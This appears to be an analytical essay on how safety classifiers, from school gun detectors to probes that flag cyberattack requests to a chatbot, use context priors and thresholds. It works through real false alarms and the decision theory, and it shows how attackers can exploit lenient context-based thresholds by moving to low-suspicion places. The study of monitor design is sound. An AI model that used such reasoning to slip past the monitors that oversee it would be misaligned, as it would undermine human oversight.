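# Should safety classifiers use situational context, given that adversaries can exploit it?

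## What a safety classifier knows about the situation, and two false alarms at schools

A safety classifier scores an input for danger and acts when the score is high enough. The input may be a frame from a security camera, a message to a chatbot or a file on a student's laptop. The action may be an alarm, a block or a referral to a human reviewer. Schools buy these systems to find guns, and companies that run chatbots use them to catch requests for help with serious harm. In both settings, real threats are rare, but harmless things that look a little like threats are common.

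The score measures how strongly the input resembles what the classifier looks for. The operator chooses a threshold, and the classifier raises an alarm when the score is above it. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless input, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise one. A miss is a real threat that raises no alarm. The detection rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the miss rate is the share that do not. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. The safety consultant Kenneth Trump told Blad (2026), in *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety*, that schools can cut false alarms by turning down a detector's sensitivity, but that they then risk missing the guns and knives they bought it to find.

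Everyday school supplies make that trade difficult. Blad found that spiral-bound notebooks, instrument cases and water bottles repeatedly set off the most popular systems, and that some districts have students hold their laptops above their heads as they walk through. At Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania, errors ended a trial of Wi-AI, a CurvePoint detector that looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, and the superintendent said the system was nowhere near that. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield was a test site and blamed "environmental challenges".

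Even 95 percent accuracy would have been hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of inputs that really are threats. Where almost nobody carries a gun, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right more than 99 percent of the time. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless students would produce about 50 false alarms every morning in a school of 1,000. When the base rate is tiny, a single accuracy figure shows very little about how often a detector misses threats or raises false alarms.

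The base rate also differs between situations. A context prior is an estimate of how likely a threat is in a given situation, made before looking at the object or message itself. A long dark shape in a school corridor on a weekday morning calls for a different estimate than the same shape at the door of a rifle club. The prior can be wrong or out of date. When it is low, an operator may reasonably require a higher score before calling the police.

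Such an estimate uses three kinds of knowledge. The first covers place and time, such as the building, the room, the hour and whatever is on the calendar. The second covers the scene around an object, which includes clothing, posture, lighting and the other things in the picture. The third covers who is holding the object or sending the message, and what that person or account normally does. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) mentions in passing that students in Kansas sued their district because a monitoring tool had flagged their art projects as pornography. It would have been useful there to know that the accounts belonged to students taking art, which is knowledge of the third kind.

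A classifier can get context in two ways. Explicit context is a separate input or rule, such as a schedule that changes the threshold after dark. Learned context is what a model picks up from the surroundings in its training data, whether or not its makers intended it. For example, gun detectors are usually trained on large collections of images of people holding guns, so they may learn how people stand when they aim a rifle as well as what a rifle looks like.

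### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

On 9 December 2025 police hurried to Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, after an alert from ZeroEyes, a company whose software scans the school district's security video for weapons. The alert described a man in camouflage pointing a suspected weapon down the hallway, held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school locked down. An officer searched classrooms, found nobody matching the description and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told the officer that, on a closer look, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, the officer found a student in a military costume with a clarinet.

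The student had dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. The costume included a tactical vest, according to WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County*, which drew on the police report. The student told the officer he had not realised how he was holding the clarinet. Police took no further action.

At ZeroEyes, trained employees, many of them with military or law enforcement experience, review each image before an alert goes out, so at least one of them must have confirmed the detection. People who looked again a few minutes later saw an instrument. Chad Marlow, who studies school security for the American Civil Liberties Union, gave The Washington Post a plausible explanation. When software has flagged a gun and a reviewer believes that seconds matter, the reviewer will lean towards calling it a gun.

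"We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," said Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes. The district's superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended, and the principal warned families in a letter about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon on campus. By the definitions above, the alert was a false alarm, because the input was harmless. Alaimo's claim makes more sense as a claim about the decision, which could be sound on the evidence even though it turned out wrong. He said the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", so he thought it better to send police. Whether that decision was sound depends on which evidence should have counted, and the available context gave reasons both for and against sending them.

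| Fact | Kind of context | Effect on suspicion | Visible in the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflage and tactical vest | Scene | Raises it | Yes |
| Object held like a shouldered rifle | Scene | Raises it | Yes |
| Dress-up day | Place and time | Lowers it | No |
| A band room in the building | Place and time | Lowers it | No |
| The "man" was a student of the school | Person | Lowers it | No |

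The pictures contained everything that raised suspicion but not the facts that would have lowered it, which were in the school calendar, the floor plan and the enrolment list. A classifier that receives only pictures therefore gets one-sided context, as does a reviewer at the company's headquarters who looks at the same pictures.

The calendar might not have prevented the lockdown. A dress-up day explains the camouflage and the vest, but not why someone appears to be aiming at a door, and a cautious reviewer might have sent the alert for the pose alone. Still, the costume clearly affected how people judged the case afterwards. "It wasn't a child in street clothes," said Kylee Ciullo, a parent who defended the system and complained that the letter to families had not mentioned the clothing.

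### The bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School

Seven weeks earlier, on the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, waiting for a ride home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of Doritos. The district uses Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert that examines footage from existing cameras for objects resembling firearms. Omnilert's own staff look at flags that meet a set threshold and forward some of them to the district, where safety staff validate or cancel each alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline:

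- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert issues the alert.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: two district safety officials and a police department representative review it and cancel it.
- 7:17 p.m.: the principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, the police officer who works with the school. Because it is after hours, that officer calls the local precinct.
- 7:23 p.m.: the first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

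The police arrived seventeen minutes after the alert was canceled. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and traced the gap to the way the messages reached people. The Baltimore Banner reported that five people in the school system and ten in the police department received the notification. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators wrote that doing this on a phone could cause a user to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that text only after police had cleared the grounds. The investigators also warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

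The account of what happened next comes mainly from the students' complaint. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the group, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four onto their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. When the search turned up nothing, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away.

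The four sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them, lists the defendants in *Omnilert Litigation* as Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. The students allege unlawful stops and searches, inadequate school procedures and negligence by the company. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The Baltimore Sun (2025) reported that Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" soon after the incident but said the system had responded as designed.

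To explain why the software flagged a bag of chips, a company spokesperson pointed to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general put more weight on Allen's hand. Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at a slight angle, near hip or pocket level, and the investigators concluded that the perceived threat came from the hand's position and angle. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) summarises their finding as a combination of hand movement, the object's position and its reflective surface. In both explanations, the object's surroundings contributed to the alarm, much as the pose did in Florida. The district describes its alerts as "based on objects, not individuals", but posture could still affect them, because the way someone holds an object affects how it looks to a camera.

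Again, the image didn't show the facts that would have lowered suspicion. Practice had just ended, the coach had handed out the Doritos, and players were waiting at the picnic tables. The time of day did affect how people responded, and it made the response worse. During the school day the resource officer might have dealt with the report on the spot, but after hours it went to a precinct whose officers knew only that someone suspicious might have a weapon.

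Context about the person is the most disputed part of the case. Allen is Black, and his family suspected racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software doesn't use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. That finding rules out race as explicit context but is weaker evidence against learned context, since a model that never receives a person's race as an input can still perform differently on different people if its training images were uneven. Settling that would require comparing error rates across groups. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, doubts the finding. He also asked whether the principal would have called anyone if the boys had been white, which no test of the software could answer.

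### What the inspector general's figures measure

According to the complaint, the software gave the Kenwood image a 90 percent probability of showing a firearm. The inspector general's figures make it hard to believe that nine in ten images with that score contain one. Omnilert's monitoring operation filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software initially flagged. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. Perhaps 90 was an unusually high score. If not, the number measures resemblance to a gun and doesn't account for how rarely anyone brings a gun to a school in Baltimore County.

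The students' complaint, citing the same investigation, alleges that more than 99 percent of alerts were false positives. Matthews objects that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert can be reasonable, and even correct about what the object resembles, without anyone needing to call the police, so the alerts that did not need police include more than just false alarms.

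A second difficulty is that the false alarm rate is a share of all harmless inputs, while the inspector general's percentages are shares of flags and alerts. Converting one to the other would require counting the harmless objects that passed in front of the district's cameras, which numbered more than 7,000 according to the district and 9,500 according to the inspector general. The two figures can be far apart. Suppose, for illustration, that in one year the cameras record ten million objects in people's hands and that ten of them are guns. A classifier with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. More than 99 percent of its alarms would be false, even though it judged 99.99 percent of the harmless objects correctly.

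Multiplying the two figures gives at best a rough indication, because Matthews gives dates for the alerts that reached the district but no period for the 96 percent. If both covered the same two years, fewer than four in every 10,000 software flags would have led to a call to the police. Neither figure accounts for missed guns, since those produce no alerts to count.

The figures do show the work the system creates for people. Staff in the district have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than ten in every thousand required the police. The Kenwood alert had passed through the company's filter. The district's reviewers judged it harmless within two minutes, as they did the great majority of alerts, but armed officers still came.

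### The missed gun at Antioch, and two attitudes to error

In January 2025, nine months before the Kenwood alert, a 17-year-old shot and killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. The attacker then died of a self-inflicted gunshot wound. The school had Omnilert's software, but it raised no alarm before the shooting because the attacker was too far from the cameras for it to detect the weapon, according to CNN reporting that The Washington Post cites. In May 2026, an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. The student argues that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on those claims.

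School officials fear misses like the one at Antioch most, but that case supports low thresholds less than it seems to. The system appears to have missed the gun because the cameras did not capture it clearly enough, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a lenient setting for that place or hour was the cause. A lower threshold catches threats that scored a little too low. It does not help much with a handgun that occupies a few blurred pixels, unless the operator is willing to accept alarms on nearly everything else that size.

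Alaimo told The Washington Post that superintendents, police chiefs and security directors want an alert whenever there is "a fraction of a doubt". ZeroEyes reports finding more than 1,000 weapons in three years across 48 states. In March 2026, police in Nashville arrested a 17-year-old after a different AI detector found a loaded handgun in the student's backpack. An official who weighs a wasted half hour against a child's death will readily choose a low threshold for alerts.

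The comparison leaves out some of the harm from false alarms. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of "alarm fatigue", in which people who receive many false alarms tend to take the next one less seriously. She also warned of what can happen when armed police enter a school expecting a gunman. The Kenwood incident supports the second warning. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that the evening could have gone worse if Allen had panicked or run, or if a car had backfired nearby. There is less evidence of fatigue. One would expect it when thousands of alerts include very few emergencies, but the principal at Kenwood made the opposite mistake and treated a cancelled alert as a live one.

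Under a uniform rule, which applies one threshold everywhere, officials can reduce false alarms like the one at Kenwood only by accepting more misses, and vice versa. A context rule, which uses different thresholds in different situations, might avoid this trade-off by being lenient where threats are very unlikely and strict elsewhere. With the school calendar as an input, a classifier at Lawton Chiles could have given less weight to camouflage on 9 December. But it would have done so for anyone who came through the doors that day, and every student knew the date. Should a safety classifier use what its operators know about a situation when the people it is meant to catch may know it too, and if so, within what limits?

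## How a context prior changes the decision to raise an alarm

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine a context prior with what the classifier then sees. The rule is easiest to use in odds. If p is the base rate in some place, the odds of a threat before looking are p/(1 − p), so a base rate of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. The evidence comes in through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed score is if the object is a gun than if it is harmless. Multiplying the two gives the new odds:

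odds of a threat after looking = likelihood ratio × p/(1 − p)

Suppose a camera picks up an object, and the classifier gives it a score that is 20 times more likely for a gun than for other objects. At a site where one in 10,000 objects the camera picks up is a gun, the chance that this one is a gun is about 1 in 500. At a site where only one in a million is a gun, the chance is about 1 in 50,000. The image is equally strong evidence at both sites, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

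The rule may also explain the 90 percent that the software allegedly gave the bag of Doritos at Kenwood. If half the images in the model's training data showed guns, the starting odds were even, and a 90 percent output implies a likelihood ratio of 9. At a school where one gun-like object in 10,000 is a gun, the same evidence gives a probability below 0.1 percent. *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets with a Small Number of Minority Samples* (Choi and Seo, 2025) proves a general form of this correction. An ideal classifier can be adjusted to new base rates, without analyzing the image again, by shifting its output for each class by the difference between the logarithms of that class's new and old base rates.

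### When an alarm is worth its cost

A probability alone does not settle whether to raise an alarm, since that also depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Write C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_M for the cost of a miss, and let q be the probability of a threat after looking. Staying silent costs q × C_M on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − q) × C_FA. The alarm is the cheaper choice when the odds q/(1 − q) exceed C_FA/C_M. Putting Bayes' rule in place of those odds and moving the prior to the other side gives the cost-minimising rule:

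raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio > (C_FA/C_M) × (1 − p)/p

The MIT lecture notes *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* (2015) derive the rule this way, by comparing two expected costs for a single observation. *Introduction to Detection Theory* (Nowak, 2011) instead divides all possible observations into a region where the detector raises an alarm and a region where it stays silent, then adds up the expected costs over both. The total is smallest when each observation is in the region where it adds less, which gives the same inequality. So no other way of using the same score can have a lower expected cost, provided that the base rate and the costs are right. Nowak also allows for costs when the decision is correct. A correct alarm still locks down a school, so C_M is, strictly speaking, the extra cost of missing a gun compared with catching it.

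All the evidence from the image is on the left side of the inequality, and all the information about the situation is on the right. When threats are rare, making them 100 times rarer raises the likelihood ratio required for an alarm about a hundredfold.

Google DeepMind set the threshold of a working safety classifier by minimising a weighted sum of its error rates. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier, a probe, which is a small model that reads the internal activity of the Gemini chatbot and looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50 and misses had a weight of 5. Because these weights multiply error rates rather than numbers of errors, they have to reflect how common attacks are as well as how bad each kind of error is. If one message in 100,000 were an attack,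 the ten-to-one ratio would imply that one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, even though false alarms have the larger weight.

In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues gave misses a weight of 1 and found the resulting miss rates far too high. Raising the weight to 5 has the same effect in the formula as assuming that attacks are five times more common. For the probe design the team selected, the change cut the miss rate on short attack prompts from 16.7 to 8.6 percent and raised the false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts from 0.2 to 0.7 percent.

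The formula applies to slower decisions too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it to calculate how many clean test results a regulator should see before allowing the release of an AI model. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, needs evidence strong enough to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. That takes at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

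### One classifier in two corridors

An invented example shows how much the prior can move a threshold. A school runs the same gun detector in its main hallway and in the corridor outside the band room. Over some period, a million gun-like objects pass through each place, including 100 guns in the hallway and 1 in the band corridor. The detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless objects and on 3 for guns. The detector is good but imperfect, since an occasional clarinet scores 2 and an occasional gun scores 1. Missing a gun is as bad as raising 10,000 false alarms.

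With these curves, the likelihood ratio at a score s is the height of the gun curve divided by the height of the harmless curve, which simplifies to e^(3s − 4.5). It equals 1 at a score of 1.5, halfway between the two averages, and each further point multiplies it by about 20. Setting it equal to the right-hand side of the rule and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

threshold = 1.5 + ⅓ × ln[(C_FA/C_M) × (1 − p)/p]

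In the hallway, the cost ratio of 1/10,000 and the prior odds of 9,999 to 1 against a gun almost exactly cancel, so the logarithm of their product is close to zero and the threshold is 1.5. At that threshold, 93.3 percent of guns and 6.7 percent of harmless objects score high enough to raise an alarm. In the band corridor, the odds against a gun are 100 times higher. This raises the threshold by a third of the logarithm of 100 (about 4.6), or 1.54, to about 3.04. That is slightly above the average score of a gun, so the detection rate drops to about 49 percent, while the false alarm rate drops to 0.12 percent.

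In the band corridor, a uniform threshold of 1.5 produces about 66,800 false alarms. It also has a 6.7 percent chance of missing the one gun, which counts as about 700 more false alarms, for a total of roughly 67,500. The context rule produces about 1,200 false alarms and has a 51 percent chance of missing the gun, which counts as another 5,100. Its total is about 6,300, less than a tenth of the total for the uniform threshold.

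A school board that heard only the 49 percent detection rate would probably reject the context-based rule. The argument for the rule is that it raises the alarm at the same probability of a gun in both corridors, 1 in 10,000. The uniform rule raises it at the same score, which in the band corridor means reacting to objects with a one-in-a-million chance of being a gun. For example, an object that scores 2.5 has a likelihood ratio of about 20. In the hallway, its chance of being a gun is 1 in 500, so the expected harm from ignoring it is equal to the harm from 20 false alarms, and the detector should react. In the band corridor, the chance is 1 in 50,000 and the expected harm is only a fifth of the harm from one false alarm, so the detector should not react.

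A threshold of 1.5 would be right for the band corridor if a missed gun were as bad as a million false alarms, rather than 10,000. The formula multiplies the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss by the odds against a threat, so treating misses as worse can exactly offset a lower base rate. But anyone who gives a missed gun that much weight in the corridor should do the same in the hallway, where it would lower the threshold to about −0.04 and set off alarms on half of all harmless objects.

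### The break-even point

The context rule raises fewer false alarms in the band corridor because it ignores objects that score between 1.5 and 3.04, which would set off an alarm under the uniform rule. About 65,600 of the million harmless objects score in that range, but so do 45 percent of guns. The detector can separate them only by score, so it cannot drop the alarms on clarinets and keep the alarms on guns. An attacker who chooses the band corridor over the hallway therefore raises the chance of getting past the detector from 7 percent to 51 percent.

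With a single gun in the band corridor, the context rule does much better than the uniform rule. It avoids 65,600 false alarms there and adds 0.447 of a miss per gun, which is equivalent to about 4,470 false alarms. The two rules therefore break even at 14.7 guns (65,600 / 4,470), so the context rule is slightly better with 14 guns in the corridor and slightly worse with 15. One gun is there already, so the advantage disappears if about 14 of the 100 hallway attackers move to the band corridor, even without a disguise or a better hiding place. Their departure makes the hallway safer by the same amount under both rules, because both use a threshold of 1.5 there, so it does not affect the comparison.

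The exact break-even point depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but it always lies between the two base rates, here 1 and 100 guns per million objects. The context rule has the best possible threshold for the band corridor if the rate there is 1, and the uniform rule does if the rate is 100, so the two rules must perform equally well at some rate in between. If a miss were as bad as 100,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, both thresholds would fall and the break-even point would be 10.

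The comparison so far slightly overstates the context rule's advantage, because a school that had to use one threshold in both corridors would not choose the hallway's 1.5. It would pool the two corridors, which together have 101 guns among two million objects, and set the threshold at about 1.73. The total loss over both corridors would then be about 187,000, compared with 201,000 for a threshold of 1.5 everywhere and 140,000 for the context rule. Compared with this better uniform rule, the context rule loses its advantage when the eleventh attacker moves.

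Drummond and Holte (2005) developed a way to graph such comparisons in *Cost Curves*. A fixed classifier has one error rate on harmless inputs and another on threats. If each rate is multiplied by the cost of that kind of error, the classifier's average cost moves in a straight line from the first product to the second as the base rate of threats rises from zero to one. Two classifiers perform equally well where their lines cross. In one example, based on records of credit applications in Japan, a one-question decision rule and a full decision tree have the same error rate when 44.5 percent of the cases are positive. The tree is better below that figure and the simple rule is better above it. In the band corridor, the lines of the two gun detection rules cross at 14.7 guns per million objects.

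| Guns in the band corridor | Context rule (threshold 3.04) | Uniform rule (threshold 1.5) | Best threshold for that number of guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,300 | 67,500 | 6,300 |
| 15 | 78,300 | 76,800 | 45,400 |
| 50 | 258,200 | 100,200 | 92,800 |
| 100 | 515,200 | 133,600 | 133,600 |

The context rule's cost starts far lower but rises almost eight times as fast, by about 5,100 for each extra gun, compared with 670 under the uniform rule. The last column shows the lowest possible cost, which requires somebody to know the true number of guns and reset the threshold each time. Schniter (2002), in *Hypothesis Testing*, notes that these lowest costs form a concave curve, one that bends downward. The cost of any rule tuned to one base rate is a straight line that touches the curve at that base rate and lies above it elsewhere. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) describes this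 line as a tangent. A small error in the estimated base rate therefore adds little to the cost. At a very low base rate, however, the curve bends sharply, and an estimate that is too low by a factor of 50 or 100 adds a great deal.

### Where the estimate comes from

*Session 19*, a set of Purdue University lecture slides, lists two basic problems with this approach in radar detection: finding reasonable costs and finding the prior. Schools face both problems. A false alarm can take up a few seconds of a reviewer's time or lead to armed officers handcuffing four teenagers, so any single cost assigned to it is an average over very different events.

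The obvious source for the prior is the record. Suppose a million objects pass through the band corridor and nobody ever finds a gun among them. If the true rate were three per million, this would still happen about one time in 20, so we can't use the record to distinguish a rate of one per million from a rate of three. It does practically exclude a rate of 15, assuming somebody would eventually have learned of the guns. That seems to put the corridor safely below its break-even point, but the record was collected before the new threshold gave attackers a reason to prefer the band corridor.

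Drummond and Holte distinguish three base rates that are easy to confuse: the share of threats in the training data, the share in the test data and the share the classifier meets in use. Only the last belongs in the formula. The other two can be very different from it. For example, a well-known DNA dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although the natural ratio is about 1 to 20. A gun detector's training set probably exaggerates the share of guns far more, since a realistic set would contain almost none.

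People who look for rare things adjust their thresholds, usually without being told to. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the share of missed targets from 7 to 30 percent. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that studies consistently trace this effect to a shift in how much evidence people demand, and much less to a reduced ability to see the target. False alarms usually fall at the same time, as the formula would predict. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

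In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people became more reluctant to report a rare target only when they learned after each image whether they had been right. A short run of images with many targets, also with feedback, made people more willing to report a target when they returned to images with few targets.

When a system has human reviewers, this risks counting the same prior twice. A reviewer who knows that nothing ever happens near the band room may discount an alert from there without knowing that the software has already done so. If both applied the full hundredfold discount to the same evidence, the effective threshold would be about 4.6 and the system would catch roughly 6 percent of guns. A model with learned context could cause the same problem if its operator added an explicit rule. The reviewers at Lawton Chiles seem to have erred in the opposite direction,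 so it is hard to predict from the base rate alone which way reviewers will err.

### Rules that do not trust the estimate

Operators who doubt their prior can use a minimax rule from detection theory. It minimises average loss for the worst base rate, the one at which the lowest achievable average loss is highest. *Session 19* presents it as a contest with an adversary who knows which detector the operator would use at every base rate and picks the base rate that does the most damage. Unlike a rule tuned to any other base rate, the minimax rule guarantees that the average loss will never exceed the worst-case figure, whatever the true base rate.

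Schniter equivalently describes the minimax rule as the one that minimises the larger of two expected costs, that of a harmless input and that of a threat. In the corridor example, the two are equal at a threshold of about −0.78. The worst base rate is one gun in every 12 objects. It is not 100 percent, because if every object were known to be a gun, the detector could always raise the alarm without error. The resulting rule catches more than 99.9 percent of guns, but it sets off an alarm on 78 percent of harmless objects, and it costs about 782,000 per million objects however many guns there are.

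No school would run such a detector, and none needs protection against a base rate of one gun in 12 objects. A more sensible version limits the base rate it guards against. If the school is sure that no more than 100 guns per million objects will ever come through the band corridor, the worst case is 100 per million, and the minimax threshold is 1.5. The band corridor is then treated the same as the hallway, and the saving from context disappears. Even that is too pessimistic for the school as a whole, since the same 100 attackers cannot be in both places. To find the best rule against adversaries who move, the school has to choose both thresholds together.

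A minimax classifier is harder to train from data than to define. Choi and Seo train a neural network by alternately fitting it to a target base rate and shifting that target towards the class it handles worst. The shift requires a reliable estimate of the error rate for every class, and the expected squared error of that estimate grows as the number of examples in the class shrinks. There are very few examples of guns on school cameras, the class that matters most here.

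The Neyman–Pearson rule needs neither a base rate nor costs. The operator sets a limit on one of the two error rates and minimizes the other within that limit. This again gives a threshold on the likelihood ratio. *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses* explains that no other test with an equal or lower false alarm rate can detect more. With a limit of 1 percent on false alarms, the threshold in both corridors is 2.33 and the detector catches 75 percent of guns. In the band corridor, the total cost is about 12,500, twice that of the context rule but far less than that of a threshold of 1.5. In the hallway, the total cost is 260,000, nearly double the 134,000 of the best threshold there, because a quarter of the 100 guns get through. The rule ignores the base rate, so it cannot become stricter where guns are more common.

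The choice of which error to limit matters because the other error rate has no limit and can be high. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) show this with COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. A standard Neyman–Pearson classifier kept the error rate it was set to limit below 25 percent in most trials, but the other was well above 25 percent. Rava and Gang instead let the classifier leave uncertain cases undecided and pass them on for further assessment. It then meets limits on both error rates among the cases it decides. Kramár and colleagues similarly have their probe pass uncertain prompts, about 8 percent of the total, to a larger language model.

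For a safety classifier, it may be more natural to limit misses than false alarms. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) studies this kind of problem, in which a classifier must keep accuracy on a priority class above a set level and then do as well as possible on the other class. It also shows that a classifier trained in the usual way falls short of the set level on average, so an operator who needs 90 percent detection should aim higher. Requiring a minimum detection rate in every corridor would limit the effect of context without removing it. Setting a separate false-alarm limit for each corridor would not, because a school that allowed 7 percent in the hallway and 0.12 percent outside the band room would recreate the context rule and its weakness.

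The guarantee that Rava and Gang prove still holds when the share of threats changes, as long as the threats still look the same. An attacker who walks to another corridor changes only that share. If the attacker also changes how the gun looks to the camera, the average score of a gun moves away from 3, which makes the detection rates of all these rules wrong, including those that never used a base rate.

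## How much accuracy context adds when nobody is trying to deceive

In the example of the two corridors, context removed about 98 percent of the false alarms outside the band room, but the numbers were invented. Studies of species identification in wildlife photographs provide real ones. Photographs of animals and plants often come with a place and a date, which can help distinguish the many species that look alike but live in different regions. Experts can also check the labels. The animals do not change their habits to mislead a classifier, so the results show what context can add when nobody adapts to it.

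*Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona, 2019) opens with the European toad and the spiny toad, which look much the same but tend to live in different parts of Europe. Knowing where a photograph was taken often makes it possible to tell which toad it shows, even when the photograph alone is not enough.

### Three ways to add context

Mac Aodha and colleagues leave the image classifier as it is and train a second model on places and dates alone. For each species, this model estimates how likely it is to occur at a given latitude, longitude and time of year. Multiplying the two outputs gives the combined answer:

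P(species | image, place and time) ∝ P(species | image) × P(species | place and time)

The symbol ∝ means that the products must be rescaled to sum to one across all species. The formula follows from Bayes' rule under two assumptions. The first is that all species are equally common overall; otherwise, each product would have to be divided by the species' overall frequency. The second is that the image and the location are independent once the species is known, so that a picture of a spiny toad gives no further clue to where it was taken. Backgrounds often violate this second assumption. If a classifier has learned to associate sand with a desert species, it has already used information about the location, and multiplying by the prior counts that information again. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds can reveal the location but assume that the formula is good enough.

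Suppose the image classifier gives the spiny toad 80 percent and the European toad 20 percent, while the prior for that location gives the spiny toad 1 percent and the European toad 99 percent. Multiplying the two and rescaling to 100 percent gives the European toad 96 percent. If a clearer image had led the classifier to give the spiny toad 99.9 percent, the spiny toad would still have 91 percent after the prior was applied. A multiplied prior is therefore soft, meaning that strong evidence from the image can overcome it.

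How soft the prior is depends on how the model treats species that nobody has recorded at a place. People usually report only the animals they see, so the records contain no confirmed absences. Mac Aodha and colleagues train their model to treat unrecorded species as absent because this lets the prior push down wrong answers aggressively, though they call it "a very strong assumption". The model fills in the gaps between nearby records, and its estimates never reach zero, so a species never recorded at a place receives a heavy penalty there but remains possible.

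A list of allowed labels is stricter than a raised threshold. SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for camera traps (motion-triggered wildlife cameras), removes species not known to occur in the country where the camera stands. It will not label an Australian image "lion", however high the lion's score. Sharma and Zhao (2026), in *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, recommend this filter because it reduces false positives, but they warn that it can suppress the correct label for escaped or introduced animals. Users can switch the filter off. Removing "gun" from a gun detector's list in the band room would be equivalent to setting an infinite threshold there.

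Lists of local species can also be too broad to help much. For a contest to identify plants from southwestern Europe, *Tile-Based ViT Inference with Visual-Cluster Priors for Zero-Shot Multi-Species Plant Identification* (2025) kept only species recorded in France, Spain, Italy or Switzerland. This cut the candidates from 7,806 to 4,981, but the test images contained only about 800 species.

A system can use a list of local species without always ruling out the others. The identification app of iNaturalist, a platform where volunteers upload and identify wildlife photographs, normally suggests only species that look similar and are expected nearby. According to iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?*, the app ignores location when no similar-looking species is expected there. This helps identify a stray animal only if it has no local lookalike. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit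 Priors and kNN Retrieval* (2026) instead limits the geographic penalty. A plant species with at least 40 records within 250 kilometers keeps its full score. A species with no records there has its score reduced by a fixed factor, so it can still rank first if the image is clear enough.

The remaining method trains a single network on images and locations together. Nobody sets how strongly it penalizes a label it has never seen at a place. The network may suppress the label or barely penalize it, and the effect may vary from one image to the next, so an operator can measure it only by testing. The network also needs retraining when new location records arrive, whereas an operator can update a separate prior on its own and leave it out whenever the location is unknown.

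### What location was worth in 2019

Mac Aodha and colleagues measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring label is correct. They used two large collections from iNaturalist and a set of everyday Flickr photographs with categories such as "band", "ford" and "ipod".

| Images | Image only | With the location prior | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist 2017 (5,089 species) | 63.3% | 69.6% | 6.3 |
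| iNaturalist 2018 (8,142 species) | 60.2% | 72.7% | 12.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018, stronger classifier | 66.2% | 77.5% | 11.3 |
| Everyday objects (100 categories) | 50.2% | 50.7% | 0.5 |

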